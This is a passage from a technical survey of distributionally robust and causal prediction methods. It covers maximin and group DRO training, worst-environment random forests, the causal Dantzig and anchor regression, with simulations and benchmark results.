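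This version depends more heavily on the linear model being correct. If the true relation is curved, the coefficients that best fit a source's patients may not fit the target's. In Guo's simulations, when the source and target predictors differed, intervals that did not account for the difference had less than 95% coverage. Using the target's data brought coverage to 95%, though the intervals were longer when $\Sigma_Q$ had to be estimated.

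The intervals cover the robust coefficients, or the robust prediction $x^\top b^*$ for a patient with characteristics $x$. The average outcome of such patients at the new hospital can be far outside the interval, because the hospital's coefficients may differ from $b^*$.

### Treatment rules

Intervals for $x^\top b^*$ are useful for treatment decisions. Suppose $x^\top b_e$ is the benefit of a treatment for a patient with characteristics $x$ in group $e$. A rule for all groups could treat patients for whom $x^\top b^*$ is positive, and the interval shows whether the sign is clear.

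Guo links this use to maximin projection, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2018 for groups with different treatment effects. Only the direction of the coefficient vector affects the sign, so maximin projection finds the unit vector $\beta$ that maximises the smallest inner product $\beta^\top b_e$. With Euclidean length, this vector points from the origin towards the closest point of the hull, provided the hull does not contain the origin.

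The guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so individual patients can still receive a harmful treatment. In the earlier example with coefficient vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -0.5)$, the maximin effect is $(1, 1)$. If these vectors describe the benefit of a treatment, a patient with characteristics $(0, 1)$ would get the treatment, although it harms such patients in the second group.

### Nonlinear models and air pollution in Beijing

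Wang and colleagues extend the target-population version to any regression method, such as random forests or neural networks. The procedure works like magging, with one fitted model $\hat f_l$ for each source $l$, but it averages the products $\hat f_k(x)\hat f_l(x)$ over the target's predictors. The sources can share their fitted models without sharing individual records.

Errors in the fitted models bias these averages. To estimate the part of the bias due to $\hat f_l$, Wang and colleagues average

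$$\hat\omega_l(x)\,\hat f_k(x)\,\big(\hat f_l(x) - y\big)$$

over data from source $l$ that did not go into the fits. The factor $\hat\omega_l(x)$ estimates how much more common $x$ is in the target than in the source. They subtract this average and the corresponding one for $\hat f_k$. What remains is mainly the product of the two models' errors, so errors of size 0.1 leave a bias of about 0.01. In simulations with three sources, the correction improved both the weights and the final predictor. The theory gives rates at which the predictor's error shrinks, and these do not amount to a confidence interval.

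They tested the method by predicting fine-particle pollution in Beijing from the weather. Five monitoring sites were the sources and seven others were the targets. For each season from 2013 to 2016, they recorded the lowest explained variance over the seven targets. Their method had the highest value in 15 of the 16 seasons, ahead of pooling, pooling with weights that match the target's weather, and a version of group DRO that maximises the smallest explained variance. Group DRO was slightly better in winter 2015. Group DRO used a neural network while the other methods used boosted decision trees, so the comparison with it is not quite like for like.

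A few labelled observations from the target population can make the method less cautious. Wang and colleagues found the source weights that best fitted about 100 labelled observations from one site, then allowed only weights close to these. This improved the summer predictions at that site. Restricting the weights to be nearly equal helped in some years and hurt in others. A model fitted to the labelled observations alone did worst. In a simulation, such a model did better than the unrestricted robust predictor once it had 100 labelled observations, so the unrestricted predictor is most useful when the target has very few of them.

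### Classification

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) study categorical responses in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*. Their classifier is a logistic model that minimises the largest cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. As before, the target's predictors are known, and its relation between predictors and response may be any mixture of the sources' relations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also covers classification with several labelled sources and an unlabelled target.

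The method resembles the maximin effect, although its loss is not measured against a baseline. With all coefficients at zero, a logistic model gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$, so its loss is $\log C$ in every source. Minimising the largest loss is therefore the same as maximising the smallest improvement over equal probabilities. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that the method tends to favour the source with smaller coefficients when two sources differ strongly in only a few coefficients.

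The two problems with ordinary intervals also arise here, but the solution is not a simple weighted average of the sources' coefficients. Guo and colleagues use a quadratic approximation to the loss near the estimate, so they can again find the weights with a quadratic programme. They randomly perturb the estimated associations between classes and predictors. For each perturbation, they compute weights and refit the classifier with them, and then they take the union of the resulting intervals. In one simulation, 500 perturbations took about 20 seconds. The theory requires far more unlabelled observations from the target than labelled ones from any source, and it requires that the sources not be too similar.

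In simulations with 500 repetitions, the coverage of normal and bootstrap intervals fell below 95% as each problem became more severe, while the new intervals maintained 95% coverage throughout. The new intervals were about as long as benchmark intervals that used the estimate's true bias, which is unknown in practice.

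## Worst-environment training of random forests and neural networks

Magging fits a separate model in each environment before accounting for the worst case. The alternative is to train one flexible model to minimise the largest risk across environments directly. Group DRO does this for neural networks. For random forests, Freni and colleagues grow the trees in the usual way and then recompute their predictions.

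### Group DRO step by step

The standard training algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished model makes predictions without one. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$ of a network with parameters $\theta$. The largest group loss equals the largest weighted average of the group losses, so the problem is

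$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and compute the current loss in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Change the network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the reweighted loss.

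Suppose two groups have losses of 1 and 0.5, and $\eta = 0.01$. Each round multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^{0.005} \approx 1.005$, so over 1,000 rounds with the same losses the ratio grows by a factor of about 148. The weights stop changing once the losses are equal. They depend on the whole history of losses, so a group that was hard early in training can keep a large weight for some time after it has become easy.

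An earlier algorithm picked the group with the largest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that after $T$ steps of the gradual version, the worst-group loss at the averaged parameters is within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest achievable. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

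A simpler approach is to fix the group weights in advance. If the losses are convex, the worst-case solution minimises the weighted loss for some choice of weights, but finding those weights requires solving the worst-case problem first. If the losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on both, but minimising the weighted loss gives a model with a loss of 1 on one of them, whatever the weights.

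### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

Large neural networks can fit every training example. All group losses are then close to zero, so the largest is as small as the average, and group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters on three classification tasks with a misleading feature:

- In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
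- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare (1,387 of 162,770 images).
- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

Each group was one combination of the correct answer and the misleading feature. The table gives the test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent. "Ordinary" training minimises the average loss.

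| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. A network stopped early can't fit every training example, so training has to trade accuracy on some groups against accuracy on others. Ordinary training then fits the rare group poorly, and on Waterbirds it classified only 7% of that group's training examples correctly. Group DRO keeps the rare group's accuracy high, but its average accuracy is 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training stopped early. A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

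Small groups also overfit more, so a low training loss is less reliable for them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuning constant. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the method as highly sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy examples from small groups early in training. The paper addresses this with a warm-up period in which all groups keep equal weights.

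### Is balancing the groups enough?

The obvious alternative to group DRO is to sample every group equally often and minimise the average loss. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets: 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI. Only the MultiNLI gap is large relative to the standard errors, which were one to three points.

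More recent results are less favourable to group DRO. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that simple reweighting and resampling can match the best methods on most benchmarks. Deep feature reweighting, a strong version of this idea, trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits only its last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers from each group. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), it reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, against 89.9% for group DRO. On CelebA the two were level (88.3% and 88.9%, with standard deviations above one point). Deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for the held-out data, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set.

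Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works and found that the balance of the held-out data mattered most. Refitting brought large gains when these data were better balanced than the training set, but no improvement when they had the same imbalance. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis, which attributed the gains to a subtle property of how networks represent their training data. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), a method that weights individual examples when refitting part of the network also outperformed group DRO while using fewer group labels.

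In contrast, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than deep feature reweighting did, although it took longer to converge. This may be because group DRO could use all the training examples, of which most datasets had only 800, while deep feature reweighting used a small balanced subset.

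The method of balancing also matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises earlier findings that, in very large networks, discarding majority examples can reduce errors in the minority group, while giving minority examples more weight fails. This is the perfect-fit problem again, because a larger weight has no effect on a loss of zero, whereas removing examples changes what the network has to fit.

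Group DRO and resampling don't help reliably if the groups are badly chosen. In experiments on four datasets in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings improved worst-group accuracy and others reduced it, whichever of the two methods was used. Weak baselines have probably exaggerated the benefits of both methods. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets once the researchers had tuned the ordinary models properly.

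Group DRO can be useful even when nobody has recorded the groups. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied TabPFN, a pre-trained network that uses labelled rows of a table to predict outcomes for new rows. In a simulation where two of the four groups made up 90% of the labelled data, its accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was only 31% in the worst group. They clustered the network's internal representations within each class, treated the clusters as groups, and used group DRO to retrain 0.016% of the parameters. Across five benchmarks, the retrained network's average worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than that of the original network and of other robust methods that don't use true group labels.

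### Language models

Language models are trained on text from many sources, and each source can serve as a group. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DoReMi runs group DRO on a small model to decide how much of each kind of text to use when pre-training a larger one. Groups can also be levels of difficulty, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

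For training after this first stage, *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which source to train on next. Uniform sampling picks every source equally often. A second sampler uses exponential weights, as group DRO does, but here the weights depended on how much a source was improving and not simply on its loss. The paper's own sampler averages each source's recent losses, adds a bonus for sources it has not sampled lately, and picks the source with the highest total. The table shows accuracy on the worst source or test, in per cent.

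| Task and model | Uniform | Exponential weights | Recent losses plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 27.73 | 28.52 |
| Instructions and mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 21.48 | 24.22 |
| Reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 20.91 | 21.81 |
| Common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 82.56 | 84.88 |

Exponential weights beat uniform sampling in three of the four cases, in one of them by only about half a point. The new sampler was best in all four. Its average accuracy was up to 1.5 points lower than uniform sampling's in the first three cases and 3.7 points higher in the last.

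Zang and colleagues attribute the weakness of exponential weights to their long memory. The worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, depending on the type of training. In one run with two sources, exponential weights still gave more weight to the source that had been worse at first, well after the other had become worse. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and each task had only a few sources, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

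A lower worst-group loss does not always mean better output. In a structured prediction experiment in *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard reweighting reduced the average group loss compared with plain fine-tuning but lowered two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 2.11 and 1.35 points. A modified form of reweighting raised both scores by 1.13 points.

### Resetting the leaves of a random forest

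A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree divides the space of predictors into regions called leaves and predicts a single number in each, normally the mean response of the training observations there. Freni and colleagues keep the leaves but recompute all of a tree's predictions together. If $\theta_{t(i)}$ is the prediction in the leaf that contains observation $i$, they solve

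$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\big(y_i - \theta_{t(i)}\big)^2 \le z \ \text{ for every environment } e .$$

The programme minimises $z$, an upper bound on the squared error in every environment. It is convex, with one unknown per leaf besides $z$ and one constraint per environment, so standard solvers can find the optimum. Replacing squared error with explained variance or regret only subtracts a constant from the left-hand side of each constraint. The forest then averages the adjusted trees with equal weights.

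The conditions for an optimum show what the adjustment does. Let $\pi_{et}$ be the share of environment $e$'s observations that fall in leaf $t$, and let $\bar y_{et}$ be their mean response. The new prediction in the leaf is

$$\theta_t = \frac{\sum_e \lambda_e\, \pi_{et}\, \bar y_{et}}{\sum_e \lambda_e\, \pi_{et}} .$$

The weights $\lambda_e$ are the same in every leaf and are positive only for environments that tie for the largest error. Suppose two environments tie with equal weights. If a leaf holds 30% of one environment's observations, with mean 10, and 10% of the other's, with mean 2, its prediction is 8.

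The formula does not determine the value of a leaf that contains no observations from the worst environments. Freni and colleagues start the solver from the ordinary forest's predictions, so the values of such leaves stay close to those predictions. In one of their simulations, such leaves made up fewer than 1% of the total.

The perfect-fit problem also affects random forests. If every leaf contains a single observation, the ordinary tree already fits the training data exactly, so the adjustment changes nothing. In simulations, the adjusted forest's advantage over an ordinary forest shrank as the minimum leaf size became small. Freni and colleagues required at least 15 or 30 observations per leaf in most of their simulations.

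### Local and global variants

The adjustment keeps the ordinary algorithm's boundaries between leaves, which may not suit the worst environment. Freni and colleagues therefore also tried to minimise the largest error while growing the tree. Unlike in an ordinary tree, splitting one leaf then affects the best predictions in the others, because the split can change which environment has the largest error.

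The local variant ignores this complication. For each possible split, it chooses the predictions in the two new leaves that minimise the largest error and keeps the predictions in all other leaves fixed. The global variant recomputes the predictions in every leaf for each possible split, which is much slower.

The comparison of the variants used 1,000 observations from three equal-sized environments. The single predictor was uniform between −4 and 4, and the regression function was a line with a bend at zero. Its slopes to the left and right of zero were −0.5 and 4 in the first environment, 3 and 0.5 in the second, and 2.5 and 1 in the third. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

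| Method | Largest squared error | Pooled squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaves adjusted afterwards | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Local variant | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| Global variant | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Ideal worst-case predictor | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

The ideal predictor has slopes 1.25 and 2.25, halfway between the first two environments, which tie for the largest error. Adjusting an ordinary forest's leaves after training came close to this ideal, cutting the forest's largest error by a third but raising its pooled error by 6%. The global variant took nearly 40 times as long to compute and was barely better. Its error is slightly below the ideal predictor's only because of sampling variation. The local variant was worse than the adjustment after training on both measures, since it never revises earlier leaves.

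Freni and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary trees and choosing only their weights in the average, which reduced the largest error to 20.90. They used the simple adjustment in all their other experiments. They prove that the adjusted predictions converge to the best worst-case values for a tree whose leaves are fixed, but the proof does not establish whether the leaves are well placed.

### Why magging can miss the best predictor

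The formula for the leaves also explains why magging can fail when the predictors' distributions differ. Let $p_e(x)$ be the density of the predictors in environment $e$ and $f_e(x)$ the regression function there. For given weights $\lambda_e$, the function that minimises the weighted average of the squared errors is

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_e \lambda_e\, p_e(x)\, f_e(x)}{\sum_e \lambda_e\, p_e(x)} .$$

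If the densities are the same, they cancel, and $f$ is a weighted average of the regression functions with the same weights at every $x$. Magging computes an average of this form. If the densities differ, the best predictor gives more weight to an environment's regression function where observations from that environment are common, which fixed weights cannot do.

In the earlier example with slopes 3, −3 and 2, the best worst-case predictor has $\lambda = (1/2, 1/2, 0)$. To the right of zero, observations are nine times as common in the first environment as in the second, so the predictor's slope there is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 2.4$. Its slope to the left of zero is −2.4. Magging must use the same weights on both sides, so it can only produce a straight line, however much data it has.

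### Tests against magging and group DRO

Freni and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with five predictors and measured the largest squared error on fresh data from the training environments. They used forests as the separate models in magging and set all the worst-case methods to minimise squared error.

In the first test, the predictors had the same distribution in every environment, but each environment had its own randomly drawn regression function. With two to eight environments and 2,000 training observations from each, the adjusted forest and magging did about equally well and both clearly beat the ordinary forest, as the theory predicts.

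Once the distribution of the predictors also varied, the adjusted forest had the lowest worst-environment error for every number of environments, while magging no longer consistently beat the ordinary forest.

The last test used five identical environments, so protecting against the worst one could not help. The adjusted forest matched the ordinary forest at every sample size. Magging did worse because each of its forests was trained on only a fifth of the data. An analyst who is unsure whether the environments differ therefore seems to risk little by adjusting a forest, at least with leaves of this size.

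Group DRO had the largest errors in all three tests, but this is weak evidence against it. Freni and colleagues tested only one neural network implementation, adapted from code by Wang and colleagues, and did not include an ordinary neural network for comparison. When the environments are identical, the worst-case and pooled objectives have the same solution, so group DRO's poor result in that case must come from the network or its training, not the objective.

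### House prices in California

The real-data test used 1990 US census data on 20,640 small areas of California. The data include each area's median house value and six other characteristics, such as income and the age of the housing. Freni and colleagues treated the 25 largest counties as environments and divided them into five folds of neighbouring counties. They trained each method on 20 counties and recorded its largest squared error over the five held-out ones.

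| Held-out fold | Ordinary forest | Adjusted forest | Magging | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The adjusted forest was best in four folds, and in three of them it was significantly better than the ordinary forest. It reduced the largest error by 23% in fold III but by only 3% to 7% in the other three, and in fold II its error was 24% higher. Freni and colleagues suggest that the counties in fold II are easy to predict, so they benefit little from a method that concentrates on difficult counties.

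They also drew 200 random sets of five test counties. The adjusted forest had the lower worst error in 126 of them, and a binomial test gave a p-value of 0.0001. That test treats the 200 comparisons as independent, but they all reuse the same 25 counties, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

A held-out county may not be a mixture of the training counties, so the guarantee for mixtures does not apply, and the gains are an empirical finding. The gains also depended on the score used to adjust the forest. Forests adjusted for explained variance or for regret had a larger worst error than the ordinary forest in four of the five folds. In fold II, both had a smaller worst error than the ordinary forest, and the regret version had the lowest of all, 0.403. The test favoured the version trained on raw squared error because it measured that same score.

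## Why causal coefficients are stable, and anchor regression

A guarantee for environments that are not mixtures of the training ones requires an assumption about what stays the same across environments. One causal assumption is that the mechanism producing the response stays fixed while the predictors shift. The causal parameter then has the same risk in every environment.

### The constant-risk argument

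Write $\beta_c$ for the causal parameter, so that the equation for the response in environment $e$ is $Y^e = X^{e\top}\beta_c + \varepsilon_Y$. The residual of the causal parameter is

$$Y^e - X^{e\top}\beta_c = \varepsilon_Y .$$

A shift changes the predictors and, through them, the response. Subtracting the causal prediction from the response removes this effect and leaves only the response's own noise, so the risk is $E[\varepsilon_Y^2]$ however strong the shift is.

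Any other vector $\beta$ leaves part of the predictors in the residual, which becomes $\varepsilon_Y + X^{e\top}(\beta_c - \beta)$. Solving the structural equations gives $X^e = C(\eta + A^e)$. Here $A^e$ is the shift, $\eta$ is the noise that reaches the predictors directly or through the response, and $C$ describes how a disturbance spreads among the variables. With $d = C^\top(\beta_c - \beta)$ and $R_0$ for the risk without any shift,

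$$R_e(\beta) = R_0(\beta) + d^\top E[A^e A^{e\top}]\, d .$$

The matrix $C$ is invertible whenever the structural equations have a unique solution, so $d$ is zero only for the causal parameter. For every other vector, a shift of size $t$ along $d$ adds a multiple of $t^2$ to the risk. If shifts can grow in every direction, the causal parameter is therefore the only linear predictor with bounded risk.

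In the river example, where rainfall $X_1$ raises the river $Y$ and the river raises the gauge reading $X_2$, the shifts enter the residual of $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ as

$$(1 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)A_1 - \beta_2 A_2 .$$

Only the causal parameter $(1, 0)$ removes both terms. The least squares coefficients $(1/2, 1/2)$ remove only the first.

The argument assumes the two conditions introduced with shift interventions: no environment acts directly on the response, and none changes the mechanism that produces it, including the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$. The formula for other vectors also requires the shift to be uncorrelated with the noise. The argument allows hidden confounders, since $\varepsilon_Y$ may correlate with the predictors, but the confounders' distribution must be the same in every environment.

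A shift in a confounder breaks the first condition. Take the version of the example with air temperature $H$, where $X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1$ and $Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y$, and suppose the temperature rises by $t$ everywhere. The causal coefficient 1 has risk $2 + t^2$, while the least squares slope of 1.5 has risk $1.5 + 0.25t^2$, which is lower for every $t$. A slope of 2 has risk 2 for every $t$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares for shifts of any size.

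### When the causal predictor is minimax optimal

The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the uncertainty set is large enough. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) call a subset of predictors invariant if the response has the same conditional distribution given that subset in every environment. The causal parents form such a subset if there are no hidden confounders and nothing acts directly on the response. The uncertainty set contains all distributions that share this conditional distribution, so the remaining predictors can relate to the response in any way. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk ignores them.

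The reason is that an adversary can always replace the remaining covariates with pure noise. This does not change the risk of a predictor that ignores them, and no other predictor can achieve lower risk once those covariates carry no information.

An analyst can test invariance across the training environments but can only assume it in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no nontrivial statement about new environments is possible without an assumption of this type.

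The invariant predictor can also do at least as well as pooled least squares on average. Suppose the extra predictor equals the response times a random factor plus noise, like a gauge whose scale and even sign vary from place to place. If the factor has mean zero across environments, pooled least squares has an average risk in new environments at least as high as that of the invariant predictor. If the mean is not zero, the same holds when the factor varies enough.

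Invariant subsets of the predictors can include effects of the response as well as its causes. If only rainfall shifts in the river example, the conditional distribution of the river level given both rainfall and gauge reading does not change. Least squares on both predictors then has risk 1/2 in every environment, compared with 1 for the causal parameter. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose the subset with the lowest validation error among those that pass an invariance test.

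*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) allows hidden confounders and nonlinear functions. Its model is $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and may depend on the confounders. The causal function $f$ has the same risk under every intervention on the predictors. If one of the possible interventions sets all the predictors to random values unrelated to the confounders, no function has lower risk than $f$ under that intervention. Since the risk of $f$ is no higher under the others, $f$ is then minimax optimal.

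Bounded shifts are different. If the gauge disturbance has mean square at most $a$, the best worst-case coefficients in the river example are

$$\left(\frac{1+a}{2+a},\ \frac{1}{2+a}\right), \qquad\text{with worst-case risk } \frac{1+a}{2+a} .$$

For $a = 2$ this risk is 0.75. It stays below the causal parameter's risk of 1 for every finite $a$, so putting some weight on the gauge always lowers the risk if the gauge's disturbance has a known limit.

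When $f$ is nonlinear and interventions push the predictors outside their training range, the data do not determine $f$ there. Christiansen and colleagues show that any guarantee then needs strong assumptions about $f$, for example that it continues as a straight line.

### The causal Dantzig

Regressing the response on its causes does not recover the causal parameter if a hidden confounder affects both. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid this problem by comparing environments. The predictors may be correlated with the causal residual, but this correlation comes entirely from the noise:

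$$E[X^e(Y^e - X^{e\top}\beta_c)] = C\,E[\eta\,\varepsilon_Y] + C\,E[A^e\varepsilon_Y] = C\,E[\eta\,\varepsilon_Y] .$$

The second term vanishes because the shift is uncorrelated with the noise, so the left-hand side is the same in every environment. In terms of the moments $Z_e = E[X^eY^e]$ and $G_e = E[X^eX^{e\top}]$, it equals $Z_e - G_e\beta_c$. Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another removes the unknown confounding:

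$$Z_1 - Z_2 = (G_1 - G_2)\,\beta_c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_c = (G_1 - G_2)^{-1}(Z_1 - Z_2)$$

if the difference $G_1 - G_2$ is invertible. The estimator replaces these moments with sample averages. It has the same form as least squares, with differences between environments in place of the moments themselves.

Suppose the second environment of the river example adds independent shifts with variance 1 to rainfall and variance 4 to the gauge. The equations are then $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 + 5\beta_2 = 1$, and their only solution is the causal parameter $(1, 0)$.

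If only rainfall shifts, both equations become $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$. Every vector on this line solves them, including the least squares coefficients. In general, suppose one environment has no shift and the shifts in each of the others vary in all directions among the variables they affect. The data then identify the causal parameter if and only if every predictor shifts in at least one environment. Otherwise, all solutions have the same residual distribution in every training environment, and in any new environment whose shifts affect only predictors that shifted in training.

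Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated a response with one cause and two other predictors, plus a hidden confounder. They drew 1,000 observations from each of two environments that differed only in the noise variance of the predictors (1 versus 4). The true coefficients were $(0, 1, 0)$ and the estimates were $(-0.04, 1.00, 0.03)$, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.11.

Instrumental variables regression, the standard method for hidden confounding, would fail on these data. An instrument is an observed variable that affects the response only through the predictors. The method uses changes in mean caused by the instrument, but the environments here have equal means. It also needs at least as many instruments as predictors, whereas the causal Dantzig can work with two environments, however many predictors there are. If the shifts are weak, though, $G_1 - G_2$ is nearly singular and the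 estimates are noisy. For such cases, and for data with more predictors than observations, a penalised version finds small coefficients that nearly satisfy the equations.

Bühlmann describes a comparison of methods using data from real interventions in yeast. The data record the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples from ordinary yeast and 1,479 from strains with one gene deleted. The task was to predict which unseen deletions would strongly change the activity of another gene. Only the causal Dantzig and invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of predictors for invariance, did noticeably better than random guessing. Both methods made very few predictions, so the result concerns only the strongest effects.

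### Anchor regression

Anchor regression aims for good predictions under shifts of limited strength, whether or not the data identify the causal parameter. It requires an observed source of the shifts, the anchor $W$, which nothing else in the system influences. The anchor can be a continuous variable or a set of environment indicators. The shift in the training data is $MW$, where the unknown matrix $M$ describes which variables the anchor shifts, which may include the response and hidden confounders.

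Let $r_\beta = Y - X^\top\beta$ be the residual, with all variables centred over the pooled data. The anchor explains the part $E[r_\beta \mid W]$, which is simply the mean residual in each environment if the anchor is an environment label. Anchor regression puts a separate weight $\gamma$ on this part:

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_\beta\ E\big[(r_\beta - E[r_\beta \mid W])^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(E[r_\beta \mid W])^2\big] .$$

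With $\gamma$ above 1, the method accepts somewhat larger errors within environments in return for mean residuals closer to zero.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective is exactly a worst-case risk. Because the model is linear, the residual under a new shift $v$ is $u_\beta^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ for some vector $u_\beta$ that depends on the coefficients. The shift is uncorrelated with the noise, so the risk is

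$$E[(u_\beta^\top\varepsilon)^2] + u_\beta^\top E[vv^\top]\,u_\beta .$$

Let the uncertainty set contain all shifts $v$ with $E[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma\, M E[WW^\top] M^\top$, so that their second moments are at most $\gamma$ times those of the training shift. By the definition of this order, the second term is at most $\gamma\,E[(u_\beta^\top MW)^2]$, and the shift $v = \sqrt{\gamma}\,MW$ reaches this bound. In the training data, $u_\beta^\top MW$ is the part of the residual that the anchor explains and $u_\beta^\top\varepsilon$ is the rest. The worst-case risk therefore equals the objective for every $\beta$, so both have the same minimisers.

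The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. The method uses only changes in the mean. If the environments have equal means and differ only in their variances, the explained part is zero for every $\beta$, and anchor regression gives the least squares solution for every positive $\gamma$. The causal Dantzig can still use differences in variance, and so can causal regularisation, which penalises the difference in risk between environments.

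To compute anchor regression with environments as the anchor, the analyst multiplies the environment means of all centred variables by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, leaves deviations from those means unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares on the transformed data. The usual p-values are not valid afterwards. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out that the resulting estimators coincide with the k-class estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s.

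### From least squares to instrumental variables

Three familiar methods correspond to particular values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is pooled least squares, which is therefore optimal against shifts up to the training strength. At $\gamma = 0$, the method removes the anchor's effect from all variables, a step called partialling out, and then runs least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental variables solution, provided that solution is unique. This limit is the causal parameter if the anchor affects neither the response nor the confounders directly and provides enough independent variation to identify all the coefficients.

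An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows the whole path. The anchor $W$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X = W + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the confounder and both noise terms have variance 1. The solution is $b^\gamma = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If a new environment replaces $W$ with a shift of mean square $q$, the risks are:

| Method | Coefficient | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 5$ | $q = 20$ |
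|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 23.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 12.11 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.65 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ beats the causal coefficient until $q$ reaches 12, well beyond the strength for which it is optimal.

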